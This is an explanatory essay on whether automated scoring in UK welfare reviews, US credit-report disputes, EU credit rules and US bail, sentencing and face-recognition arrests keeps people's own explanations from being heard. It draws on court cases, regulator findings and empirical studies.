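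Claimants can ask DWP to reconsider a decision and then appeal to an independent tribunal, where a judge normally sits with a doctor and someone with experience of disability. In recent years, claimants have won roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the PIP appeals that tribunals heard, according to Ministry of Justice statistics. DWP has told Parliament that the reason tribunals most often record for overturning its decisions is "cogent oral evidence", meaning the claimant or a witness gave a convincing account at the hearing.

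An assessor might correctly report that a man walked 60 meters across a car park. At the hearing, the man says he had to lie down for two hours afterwards. Under the rules, the award depends on whether someone can do an activity safely, repeatedly and in a reasonable time, so his account can change the award without contradicting anything the assessor saw.

DWP can reasonably say that its officials made no mistake if they never had this information, but a good assessor could have asked what happened after the walk. The label "oral evidence" covers both cases where the claimant said something new and cases where the panel believed something the assessor had already heard and dismissed, and only the latter would suggest a credibility deficit.

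The overturn rate is also a poor guide to decisions that nobody appeals. Suppose DWP refuses 1,000 people and is wrong about 200 of them. If 30% of those it wrongly refused appeal, but only 4% of the rest do, the tribunal hears 60 appeals against wrong decisions and 32 against correct ones. A tribunal that never made a mistake would overturn 65% of the decisions it heard, although DWP was wrong in only 20% of its refusals. The other 140 people whom DWP wrongly refused would never reach the tribunal.

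Fewer than one in ten PIP decisions reach a tribunal, and those that do are an unusual sample. People with a strong case, good documents or an adviser have more reason to continue, while illness and exhaustion can stop others who would have won. DWP also concedes some cases before the hearing, which removes some of its clearest errors from the tribunal's figures.

Some people give up challenging a benefit decision before the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has formally reconsidered it. Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, requires claimants to communicate through an online journal, which they use both to rearrange appointments and to request a formal reconsideration. *You reap what you code* (2024), by the charity Child Poverty Action Group, found this arrangement unreliable and warned that it can dissuade people from pursuing a challenge. Because some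 claimants give up this early, a low number of appeals is not evidence that the decisions are right.

### A new model for choosing reviews

DWP is testing a machine-learning model that selects Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports the department's statement that staff will make all the decisions, and researchers' warning that the model may disadvantage some claimants. A month earlier, in an answer published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), DWP said it did not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. Both statements can be true because checking whether a claim is correct is not the same as investigating fraud. But a review can lead to a fraud investigation, and a claimant who has to produce months of bank statements may not see the difference.

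DWP agents completed about 1.15 million targeted case reviews between 2022 and March 2025 and found roughly four in five claims correct, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). The other 21% had something wrong, including claims on which DWP was paying too little. The share with errors fell from 32% in the first year to 20% in the third as the program grew, as one would expect if DWP started with the riskiest claims.

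A good model could spare many honest people a review. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 claimants who had been reviewed and concluded that the program raises significant questions about fair process. Such a small group cannot show how often reviews go wrong, but if reviews are hard on people, it is worth doing fewer unnecessary ones.

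To tell whether the model is good, DWP would need to know which flagged people were really ineligible, and it has little evidence about this. An earlier model flagged risky requests for Universal Credit advances. DWP told MPs in a letter that this model had identified around 7,000 requests in three years that an agent then rejected, saving less than £5 million. An agent's rejection doesn't prove that a request was fraudulent, especially if the agent knew that the model had rated it high-risk.

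The same problem can affect a model's training. If HMRC trained a model on its closed Child Benefit cases, the examples of ineligible people would include everyone who had failed to reply. The model might then learn to pick out people who miss letters, such as those who move often or read English poorly. If those people missed the next letter too, their silence would seem to confirm the model's prediction. DWP could avoid this by reviewing a random sample of claims alongside those the model selects. Staff would try to reach everyone who didn't answer, without knowing which claims the model had selected.

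## Credit: does the borrower's explanation reach anyone?

A welfare claimant can at least argue with the agency that decides her case. An American borrower who finds a mistake in her credit report usually takes it to a credit bureau, a company that collects lenders' records of who has repaid and sells them to other lenders. The bureau had no part in the loan, so it asks the lender who is right.

In an invented case, Elena owes $4,000 on a credit card, and the card company accepts $2,500 to settle the debt. A year later her credit report still shows $1,500 overdue, and a mortgage lender turns her down. She writes to one of the three national bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion), explains the settlement and encloses the card company's letter agreeing to it.

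### From a letter to a code

The Fair Credit Reporting Act generally gives the bureau 30 days to investigate. The bureau must consider all the relevant information Elena sent, pass that information to the card company within five business days, and delete or correct the entry if it is wrong. It must also delete an entry that nobody can verify, so on paper the companies have the burden of proof.

An employee at the bureau first turns Elena's letter into one or two codes. The bureaus send these to lenders through e-OSCAR, an online exchange that they own. In a report on the system, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2012), which is the federal agency that supervises the bureaus, listed 29 codes, including one for settlements. The form also had room for 255 characters of explanation, but only 26% of the disputes sent in 2011 included any. Bureaus could not attach documents then,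 but they can now.

Elena might have done worse on Experian's website. According to the CFPB's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) against the company, the site has no option for a settled debt, and Experian tells people in her position to choose "Account paid in full". Experian then sends the lender a general code for disputes about an account's status, although its staff use the settlement code for disputes that arrive by letter or phone. The CFPB also alleges that staff sometimes fail to attach borrowers' documents. Experian denies the allegations.

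At the card company, an employee typically looks up the account and compares it with the disputed entry. If nobody there recorded the settlement, the account still shows $1,500 overdue, and the employee confirms the entry. The same thing can happen when a bureau puts one person's debt in the file of someone with a similar name. As the CFPB pointed out, the lender will probably confirm the debt because it is real, even though it belongs to someone else.

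The card company replies with a two-digit code meaning that the entry is accurate or that the bureau should change or delete it. The company can send new account details, but it has no way to explain what it checked. The bureau follows the reply and sends Elena a standard letter.

Her explanation can therefore be lost when the bureau reduces it to a code, and again when the card company checks the code against the record she is disputing. Attaching the settlement letter solves the first problem, but solves the second only if somebody at the card company reads the letter.

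### How often borrowers are right

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published the best-known study of credit report errors in 2013. It recruited 1,001 people at random, and experts helped them review their reports from all three bureaus. Participants then disputed any mistakes that might affect their credit scores. About 26% found at least one such mistake, and 21% got a bureau to change a report. Scores changed for 13%, and 5% moved into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan.

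About four in five people who filed disputes got at least one change. That is a good reason to take disputes seriously, although they had expert help, which most borrowers lack. The study also relied on the dispute system to confirm mistakes, so if a lender wrongly verified an entry, the researchers could not count it as a confirmed error. In 2015 the FTC followed up with 121 participants who had unresolved disputes; 37 now accepted that the original information was correct, and 84 still thought at least some of it was wrong.

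An industry-funded study from 2011 found a lower rate of serious errors. According to the CFPB's summary, corrections raised the score by at least 25 points in just under 1% of the reports examined. But the study counted reports, while the FTC counted people, who each had up to three reports that could contain an error. The industry study's participants also had no in-person coaching.

Newer official figures mostly count complaints. The CFPB (2026) received about 6.6 million complaints in 2025. More than five million concerned credit or consumer reporting, up from about 150,000 in 2019. The CFPB attributes the rise partly to credit repair companies, social media influencers and AI tools that file complaints for people, sometimes about accurate debts. The total is therefore a poor measure of how common errors are.

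Figures on dispute outcomes are also hard to interpret. Over 120 days in 2012, lenders confirmed 22% of disputed entries, changed 61% and had about 14% deleted. But many large lenders automatically send the latest balance whenever they receive a dispute. Elena's dispute could count as a change because the card company had updated her debt from $1,500 to $1,530.

### Documents nobody read

In January 2025 the CFPB ordered Equifax to fix its dispute process and pay $15 million. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), Equifax processed about 765,000 disputes a month and almost always followed the lender's reply, even when the borrower's documents contradicted it. Equifax accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

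Equifax generally accepted a document only if it showed the borrower's name, address and full account number, and sometimes the lender's letterhead. It didn't tell borrowers about these criteria. If Elena's settlement letter gave only the last four digits of her account number, as many such letters do for security, Equifax could have rejected it without telling her why. Against company policy, Equifax's staff never looked at most of the documents people submitted online. If someone disputed the same entry more than twice in 90 days, Equifax presumed the later disputes were frivolous unless they contained new information.

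ProPublica (2026) reports that TransUnion had 171 people handling disputes about 38 million items in 2021. That is about 222,000 items per person, or one every 32 seconds of an eight-hour workday. Computers handled much of this work, and TransUnion says it has since hired more staff, but 171 people could not have read many letters.

Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant, had better evidence than most borrowers. A $240,000 student loan belonging to her ex-husband appeared on her credit report, and her score fell by about 85 points. The loan's account manager confirmed in a letter that she did not owe the money. All three credit bureaus still told her they had verified the debt. When she sent the account manager's letter by certified mail, TransUnion replied with a postcard saying it did not believe the dispute came from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026.

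Sheppard's case fits the institutional view better than the view that the bureaus simply trust lenders more than borrowers, because the loan's own manager agreed with her. Checking her letter would have taken someone's time, while accepting a code would have taken almost none.

The bureaus do have reasons to be cautious. Documents can be forged, and credit repair companies charge people to dispute debts they really owe. Borrowers can also make honest mistakes, such as assuming that paying off a debt removes the late payments from their history. A bureau that believed every letter would make credit reports less useful to lenders and could make loans more expensive for people who repay. But a bureau that needs to catch false disputes has reason to read the documents.

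Some courts have given the bureaus another reason not to investigate by holding that they need not resolve a dispute that depends on a legal question, such as whether someone is liable for a debt. This is understandable, since a clerk can't hold a trial, but the National Consumer Law Center's *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026) argues that the rule reverses the burden of proof. The center, which campaigns for borrowers, cites a Florida case in which a thief had pleaded guilty to identity theft and fraud. The bureau and the lender still refused to remove the debt from the victim's report, and the court found that neither was liable.

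Some mistakes leave a borrower with nothing to dispute in her credit report. For three weeks in 2022, a coding error led Equifax to send lenders wrong credit scores. Equifax said the underlying credit reports were unaffected, so a borrower who checked hers would have found every entry correct. *Atlanta's Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (Manins, 2026) reports that the company will pay $100 million to settle a class action covering around four million people.

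### Enforcement in 2026

The CFPB has since retreated from much of this work. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), a law firm's review, counts six credit-reporting cases that the agency dropped. ProPublica found that the agency had also approved an action against TransUnion in July 2024, similar to the one against Equifax, but never brought it. The Experian lawsuit continues. A judge refused to dismiss it in October 2025, and the CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc* case page lists the two sides as still exchanging evidence.

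Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in consumers' favor in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025, according to ProPublica. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025. Equifax, which had just agreed to the CFPB's order, had no similar drop. This suggests bureaus correct more when a regulator is watching, though the order did not specifically cover complaints made through the CFPB.

According to the CFPB, the three bureaus together reported relief for 2.1 million complaints in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Complaints also rose sharply, so the total could increase even as two of the bureaus helped a smaller share of people. The bureaus have also defined relief differently. The CFPB (2023) found that Equifax reported giving none in 2022, but its letters suggested that it was helping people about as often as the others.

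In June 2026 the CFPB said that people must dispute an error with the credit bureau before complaining to the agency, and that it might let bureaus send back complaints from people who had not. Someone would then have to decide whether a borrower had already disputed the entry. Around 90% of complainants say they have, according to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025). Experian recently confirmed earlier disputes at that rate or higher, but Equifax confirmed them in only about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. Borrowers are probably no less truthful about Equifax than about Experian, so the differences between bureaus more likely reflect how each one searches its records. A borrower could therefore lose access to the complaint system because of a bureau's record that she has never seen.

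It will also become harder for outsiders to check. Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database* reports that the CFPB said in August 2026 it would stop publishing complainants' accounts of what happened. State attorneys general can still enforce the federal law, and borrowers like Sheppard can sue.

### What automation did for borrowers

Scores replaced loan officers' impressions, and several studies have tested whether automated lending treats people more fairly.

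In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (2021), Will Dobbie and colleagues studied a high-cost British lender that assigned applicants to loan examiners more or less at random. This let the researchers compare borrowers whom lenient examiners would accept but strict ones would refuse. Immigrants and older people in this group were more profitable than the others, which means that examiners had held them to a higher standard. The researchers traced the bias to the lender's practice of judging examiners on short-term results, which made these applicants look less profitable than they were. They estimated that a machine-learned rule predicting long-run profit could remove the bias and earn the lender more.

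*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024), by Sabrina Howell and colleagues, examines the Paycheck Protection Program, which gave American small businesses government-guaranteed loans during the pandemic. After banks automated their lending, they made a larger share of their loans to Black-owned businesses, and the effect was larger in places with more racial prejudice. This is some of the best evidence that removing a human from the process can help people whom humans treat unfairly. Because of the guarantee, though, lenders had little need to predict who would repay, which is a prediction that scores can get wrong.

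Results for mortgages are more mixed. Robert Bartlett and colleagues found in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022) that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher interest than other borrowers who posed the same risk. Online lenders had smaller gaps than traditional ones on mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration, but similar gaps on mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Andreas Fuster and colleagues estimated that switching to machine learning would slightly increase lending overall but benefit Black and Hispanic borrowers less than others.

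In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson give one reason for such gaps. Scores predict default less accurately for minority and low-income applicants, mainly because their credit files contain less information. A better formula helps little when a file is nearly empty. These applicants might gain the most from explaining themselves, for example by showing years of rent payments that no landlord reported.

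The accuracy view therefore has a good case for preferring a score to a loan officer's hunch about an applicant. But none of these studies tested whether lenders should ignore a letter that corrects the data behind the score. A lender can correct Elena's $1,500 figure and still use the formula.

### What European borrowers can say, and to whom

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that computers make alone if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. The person must also have safeguards, including the right to give their point of view, contest the decision, and have a human step in.

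A woman known in court as OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, gave the lender a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers, such as the lender, made the decisions. This left OQ without an explanation of her score from anyone, because a lender that receives only a score can't say how SCHUFA produced it.

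In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice closed that gap (case C-634/21). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Someone in OQ's position can then tell the bureau why the score is wrong and ask a person there to reconsider it. But the ruling does not apply if the lender gives enough weight to other factors, and borrowers can seldom see how much weight a score received. Even lenders may find it hard to tell. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, bankers mostly ignored the AI grades, but the grades still changed their choices.

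To contest a score, a borrower also has to know what produced it. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a contract costing about €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated check, had judged her not creditworthy enough. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 (C-203/22) that she could require Dun & Bradstreet to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so handing over a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result could be sufficient.

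If Dun & Bradstreet claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much CK may see. In its ruling, the court linked CK's right to an explanation to her right to contest the decision. From an explanation like the one the court suggested, CK might learn that a recent change of address had lowered her score, and she could reply that the city had renumbered her street.

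The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, a newer law that countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers similar rights. If their credit check involved automated processing, they can ask the lender for a clear explanation, give their own point of view and request a human review of the decision. They don't have to prove that the lender relied strongly on the score. The directive does not cover mortgages or ordinary phone contracts like CK's, so those customers still depend on the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR to make it easier for companies to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract.

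These rights all give the borrower someone to talk to, but none requires that person to check her story with anyone else. A reviewer could satisfy her right to a review just by looking at the same score again, without learning anything new.

### How to tell whether anyone reads the letter

Bureaus could publish how often disputes lead to the correction the borrower asked for, with separate figures for disputes with and without documents. Routine balance updates should not count as corrections. People with documents probably have stronger cases, so they should succeed more often even if the documents themselves make little difference, and a large gap would therefore prove little. But if 31% of documented disputes succeeded and 30% of the rest did, the documents would almost certainly be going unread.

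An independent audit would provide better evidence. Reviewers would take a random sample of disputes that lenders had rejected, read everything the borrower sent, and call the lender or anyone else who could settle the question. If they found that the borrower was right in 40 of every 100 documented disputes in the sample, that would mean the ordinary process had missed those explanations.

Regulators could also test a remedy by choosing disputes at random and requiring the lender's employee to write one sentence explaining why the borrower's document did not settle the matter. Researchers could not fairly withhold documents from some disputes for comparison, because the law already requires bureaus to forward all relevant ones. If the written explanation led to many more correct decisions, it would be worth requiring for every documented dispute that a lender rejects.

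## Sentencing, bail and arrest: do scores change how defendants are heard?

Criminal defendants, unlike borrowers, usually get a hearing in front of the person who decides. But a risk score predicts what defendants will do, so no document can disprove it. They can correct the records behind the score or argue that they differ from the people it compares them with. Their chances of success depend on what they can find out about the score and how much weight the judge gives it.

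### From an interview to a bar chart

The COMPAS software, developed by Northpointe (now Equivant), draws on a defendant's criminal file and an interview with him. Northpointe keeps the formula secret. Researchers who tried to reconstruct it think it works roughly like a weighted sum, according to *Man and Machine*, a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026). The software compares the defendant's result with other people's and converts it to a score from 1 to 10. A score of 8 puts him in the eighth tenth of the comparison group, counting from the lowest risk, but doesn't mean he has an 80% chance of committing another crime.

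In Wisconsin, judges see a defendant's COMPAS scores in the presentence report, a background report the court orders before sentencing. A bar chart shows separate scores for the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and committing a violent crime. Wisconsin's corrections department warns that someone who is young and unemployed, had an early first arrest and has failed on supervision will get a medium or high score for violence, even with no violent offense on file. The department expects its staff to disagree with the COMPAS scores in about 10% of cases.

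Judges who set bail often see a simpler tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which adds up points for nine factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA. The tools gave a defendant who went on to reoffend or miss court a higher score than one who did not between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A defendant who says his score misjudges him could therefore easily be right.

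COMPAS remains in use. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, January 2026) examines four years of its predictions at a New Mexico jail.

### What Loomis could see

The leading American case on these scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting, but he said he had driven it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the shooting charges, but the plea agreement let the judge take them into account.

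COMPAS rated Loomis high on all three risk measures. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record on supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

Loomis could read 21 of the questions and answers in his COMPAS report. They recorded, for example, 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could not find out how the software weighted the answers, turned them into scores or used his sex. Loomis argued that it treated being a man as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men.

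The court upheld the sentence, and no justice dissented. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and dispute the scores, and that the judge had seen the same report. But even if Loomis had shown that he had 11 earlier arrests instead of 12, he could not have told the judge whether the correction would lower his score.

### What the court allowed

Judges in Wisconsin may consider a COMPAS score when they decide whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and what conditions to set. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence to give. They also may not rely on the score alone to decide on community supervision, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

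These rules are hard to apply together. A judge who concludes that an offender can't live safely in the community will usually send him to prison, so a score that influences that conclusion also influences the decision to imprison him.

The court also required a written warning in every presentence report that includes COMPAS scores. It must tell the judge that:

- Northpointe has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
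- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have asked whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
- Northpointe designed it for corrections staff to use in decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

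A judge who reads all this learns to be careful, but not whether the score in front of him is too high or too low. The justices themselves had trouble understanding the tool. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had also refused, over her objection, to let Northpointe file a brief. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. A defendant would find it hard to prove that a judge had relied on the score.

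State v. Loomis is weaker evidence that a score led a judge to disbelieve someone. The trial judge rejected Loomis's account of the shooting, explaining that it was inconsistent with the facts and that the prosecution's version fitted them better. COMPAS predicts reoffending and does not assess who was driving that night. The judge also said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, but nobody can check this, and a judge defending his own sentence has a reason to say it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

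### Question 19

Glenn Rodriguez had a better chance than Loomis of showing that his score was wrong. He was in a New York prison for taking part, at 16, in an armed robbery in which an employee died. By 2016 he had served 26 years and had gone a decade without breaking a prison rule. The parole board refused to release him that July, citing his high COMPAS score for risk of prison misconduct.

Rodriguez wrote for help to Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer, whose *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017) describes how he traced the problem to question 19. That question asks the person filling in the form whether the prisoner appears to have "notable disciplinary issues", and a staff member had answered yes. The form counts a prisoner's official disciplinary record separately, so question 19 adds a staff member's opinion to the score.

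Rodriguez could not learn how much the answer affected his score, so he asked other prisoners to show him their results. One had the same answers as his except on question 19. Another's score had dropped from 8 to 1 when he was reassessed and that answer changed from yes to no. Others had recent violence on their records but low misconduct scores because staff had answered no to question 19.

A prison rehabilitation coordinator agreed with him. She wrote in September 2016 that the answer should change and that the board should not see the original assessment again. Nobody produced a new one, and Rodriguez went back before the board in January 2017 with the same score. *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (New York Times, 2017), also by Wexler, reports that he won parole and left prison in mid-May. Wexler argues that he might have gone home much earlier if he could have examined how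 COMPAS produced his score.

Rodriguez's difficulty after September was that staff accepted his account but left the score alone, as the institutional view would predict. The secrecy of the weights made this easier, because he could not prove to the board that one wrong answer had produced the high score. The board's second decision shows that it could release someone despite a high score, though it may simply have been more impressed by him the second time.

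Northpointe could have a legitimate reason to hide its formula from competitors. Wexler answers that courts can order a company to show its methods only to the defense, which must keep them secret. The maker of STRmix, a program that analyzes DNA evidence, already has a policy of giving defendants access to its code on such terms. Its developer acknowledges the risk of leaks, but told Wexler that the business depends more on training and support than on the code.

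### When a score changes what poverty means

*Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, 2019) tested whether risk assessments influence sentencing, using 340 American judges who had experience of criminal sentencing. Each judge read about a fictional defendant and chose a sentence. The researchers varied whether the defendant was relatively poor or affluent, and whether the judge saw a risk assessment.

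The assessment made judges less likely to imprison the affluent defendant and more likely to imprison the poor one. It seems to have changed how the judges interpreted his poverty, because information about risk alone would have pushed both sentences in the same direction. Without a score, a judge may think that a hard life makes someone less to blame. A score directs attention to the risk of another crime, and the judge may then see the same hard life as a reason to expect one.

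If that explanation is right, a score could change how a judge responds to a defendant's testimony without making the judge doubt it. A man might say that he lost his job and his apartment, hoping for a lighter sentence, and the judge could believe him and give him a heavier one. The experiment did not test this, because the defendants did not speak. It also didn't give any judges the same assessment presented as a probation officer's opinion, so it can't show whether the tool's reputation for objectivity played any part.

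### Virginia: judges who kept their own priorities

In a real court, judges have more information than a short description, and their decisions have real consequences. Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges responded to the score, giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But the state's incarceration rate did not detectably fall, and neither did reoffending.

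This is partly because judges often departed from the recommendations. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a defendant's age, marriage and employment predicted more lenient departures, while Black defendants tended to get longer sentences than the tool recommended. In a simulation in which judges always followed the tool, fewer people went to prison and sentences were shorter, but reoffending rose slightly. Defendants under 23 would have fared worse relative to others. Judges seem to have treated youth as a reason for leniency, even though it raised a defendant's risk score.

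A defendant who wants a judge to hear about his age or his new job might prefer that judges use discretion rather than strictly follow the scores. Such discretion can also do harm, as the longer sentences for Black defendants show. Virginia's judges appeared to use the scores less over time, though one would expect the opposite if familiarity made them defer more.

### Kentucky: a recommendation as cover

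Kentucky is a rare case where the effect of a score can be separated from the effect of the advice that comes with it. Its tool gave defendants awaiting trial between 0 and 24 points. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*, 0–5 was low risk, 6–13 moderate and 14–24 high. Judges could already see these levels before June 2011, when the state began recommending that they not demand money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. From then on, judges were advised to be lenient with a defendant who had 13 points but not with one who had 14.

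Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared how bail decisions changed on either side of that line. Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Part of that increase occurred because the new policy also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she found that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the line.

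The recommendation mattered even for people facing minor charges who had no risk factors. The rate of lenient decisions for this group rose by about 15 percentage points, although judges could hardly have learned anything new from a low score. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made leniency safer for judges, because they could share the blame with whoever had designed the policy if a released defendant committed a crime.

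*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports similar behavior in the other direction. Just before an election, judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, and they went back to normal soon afterwards. An approaching election makes a mistake more damaging to a judge, but it gives the judge no new reason to think that an algorithm is accurate. The tool's reputation could still matter indirectly, because a judge who privately doubts a score can use it to deflect blame only if voters or newspapers respect it.

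However, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) concluded in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia that risk assessment had done little to reduce incarceration and that judges varied widely in how they used it. Their conclusion and Albright's can both be true, because Albright isolated the recommendation from other changes, and a decision not to demand money is only one step towards release. The Kentucky tool also increased racial disparities in pretrial release, according to a research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

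### A randomized trial in Dane County

The strongest design comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers provided the PSA in some cases and withheld it in others from 2017 to 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that the selection depended on case numbers, which court staff assigned in order, so it was effectively random. Judges chose between cash bail and release on a signature, which required no deposit, and were free to ignore the PSA's recommendation.

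The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Sometimes a defense lawyer also told the judge how long the defendant had lived in the area and whether he had a job or family there. The judge therefore heard the defendant's side less consistently than the police's.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report results for 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the PSA followed its recommendation about 70% of the time. They made about as many mistakes as judges who did not see it, both in demanding cash from people who would have stayed out of trouble and in releasing people who went on to reoffend.

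Judges would often agree with a tool's recommendations even if they ignored its score, so an agreement rate of 70% does not show deference. Suppose a tool recommends release without cash for 75% of defendants, and a judge who has never seen the recommendations also releases 75% without cash, for unrelated reasons. They would agree in 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of cases. Measuring the score's influence requires a comparison with cases that had no score.

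The Dane County and Kentucky results partly conflict, since the first suggests that scores have little effect and the second that recommendations have a large one. This may be partly because the researchers measured different things. Albright counted lenient decisions, while the Dane County finding concerns mistakes, and judges can change many decisions without making fewer mistakes. Local habits also differ, and a recommendation for leniency has more effect where judges usually require money bail.

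The evidence conflicts more sharply on whether judges should depart from scores. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. But in Dane County, following the PSA alone would have led to more mistakes than judges made alone, because too many people would have had to post cash bail unnecessarily. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes the method behind that comparison. The two studies involved different tools and judges, so a defendant can't assume that either the score or the judge will usually be right.

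### Face matches and alibis

When police decide whether to arrest someone on a face match, that person's account has even less influence, because police do not have to hear it first. Face recognition software compares a picture, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs and returns the people who look most similar. The culprit may not be in the database. A detective who compares the two photographs and finds them alike learns little, because the software chose that person for the resemblance. An alibi is much better evidence because it does not depend on appearance.

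In 2024, police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio over a fraudulent check. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the check. His lawsuit alleges that the detective relied on a facial recognition match alone, although department policy treated matches only as leads. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

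Officers arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, at gunpoint in July 2025 as a suspected bank thief. She spent about four months in jail before records cleared her, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face comparison software. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes how police in Jacksonville, Florida, treated lists of possible facial recognition matches as sufficient grounds for arrest. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reports that one innocent man there lost $45,000 and had to live apart from his daughter under a court order.

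CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests involving the technology in recent years. That count can't show how often matches are wrong, because it leaves out correct matches and innocent people who never cleared themselves. The cases also don't show why officers failed to check the matches. They may have thought the software was too good to need checking, or wanted to close a case quickly. Either way, a rule requiring police to look into an alibi before seeking an arrest warrant would help only if it also required them to ask the suspect for one.

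### Judges without scores

Supporters of scores can fairly reply that judges don't listen very well without them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but seemed to follow the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. In a 2001 experiment, a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. A defendant who told such a judge about his job and family ties might not have changed the decision, even though no score was involved. Judges in Kleinberg and colleagues' New York study also seemed to misuse what they noticed in the courtroom.

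Some judges use additional information well. In a later version of their override study, which covered 62 judges, Angelova and colleagues found that a minority did better than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants in cases with aggravating circumstances or violent charges. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did not predict trouble particularly well. A defendant before one of them might be better off with a score, especially if he truthfully said he had moved away but would return for trial.

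To find out whether scores make judges listen less, researchers would need to assign hearings at random to three groups, since comparing a score's accuracy with a judge's cannot settle the question. Judges would see no score in the first group, a score in the second, and the same estimate presented as a pretrial officer's own opinion in the third. The researchers would record what the defense said in every hearing and check afterwards whether it was true. Part of this is practical, as a newer PSA trial in Utah has shown. *Triage Score* (2026) reports that the trial's researchers could observe all the information judges had when they decided.

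Suppose that without a score, judges release 50% of defendants whose lawyers say nothing about work and 70% of otherwise similar defendants whose lawyers truthfully say they have a job. With a score, the figures are 60% and 65%, so mentioning the job adds 5 percentage points instead of 20. If it also adds only 5 when a pretrial officer gives the estimate, the drop comes from having any estimate, not from AI's reputation. If it still adds 20 with the officer, the drop depends on the estimate being labeled as AI's.

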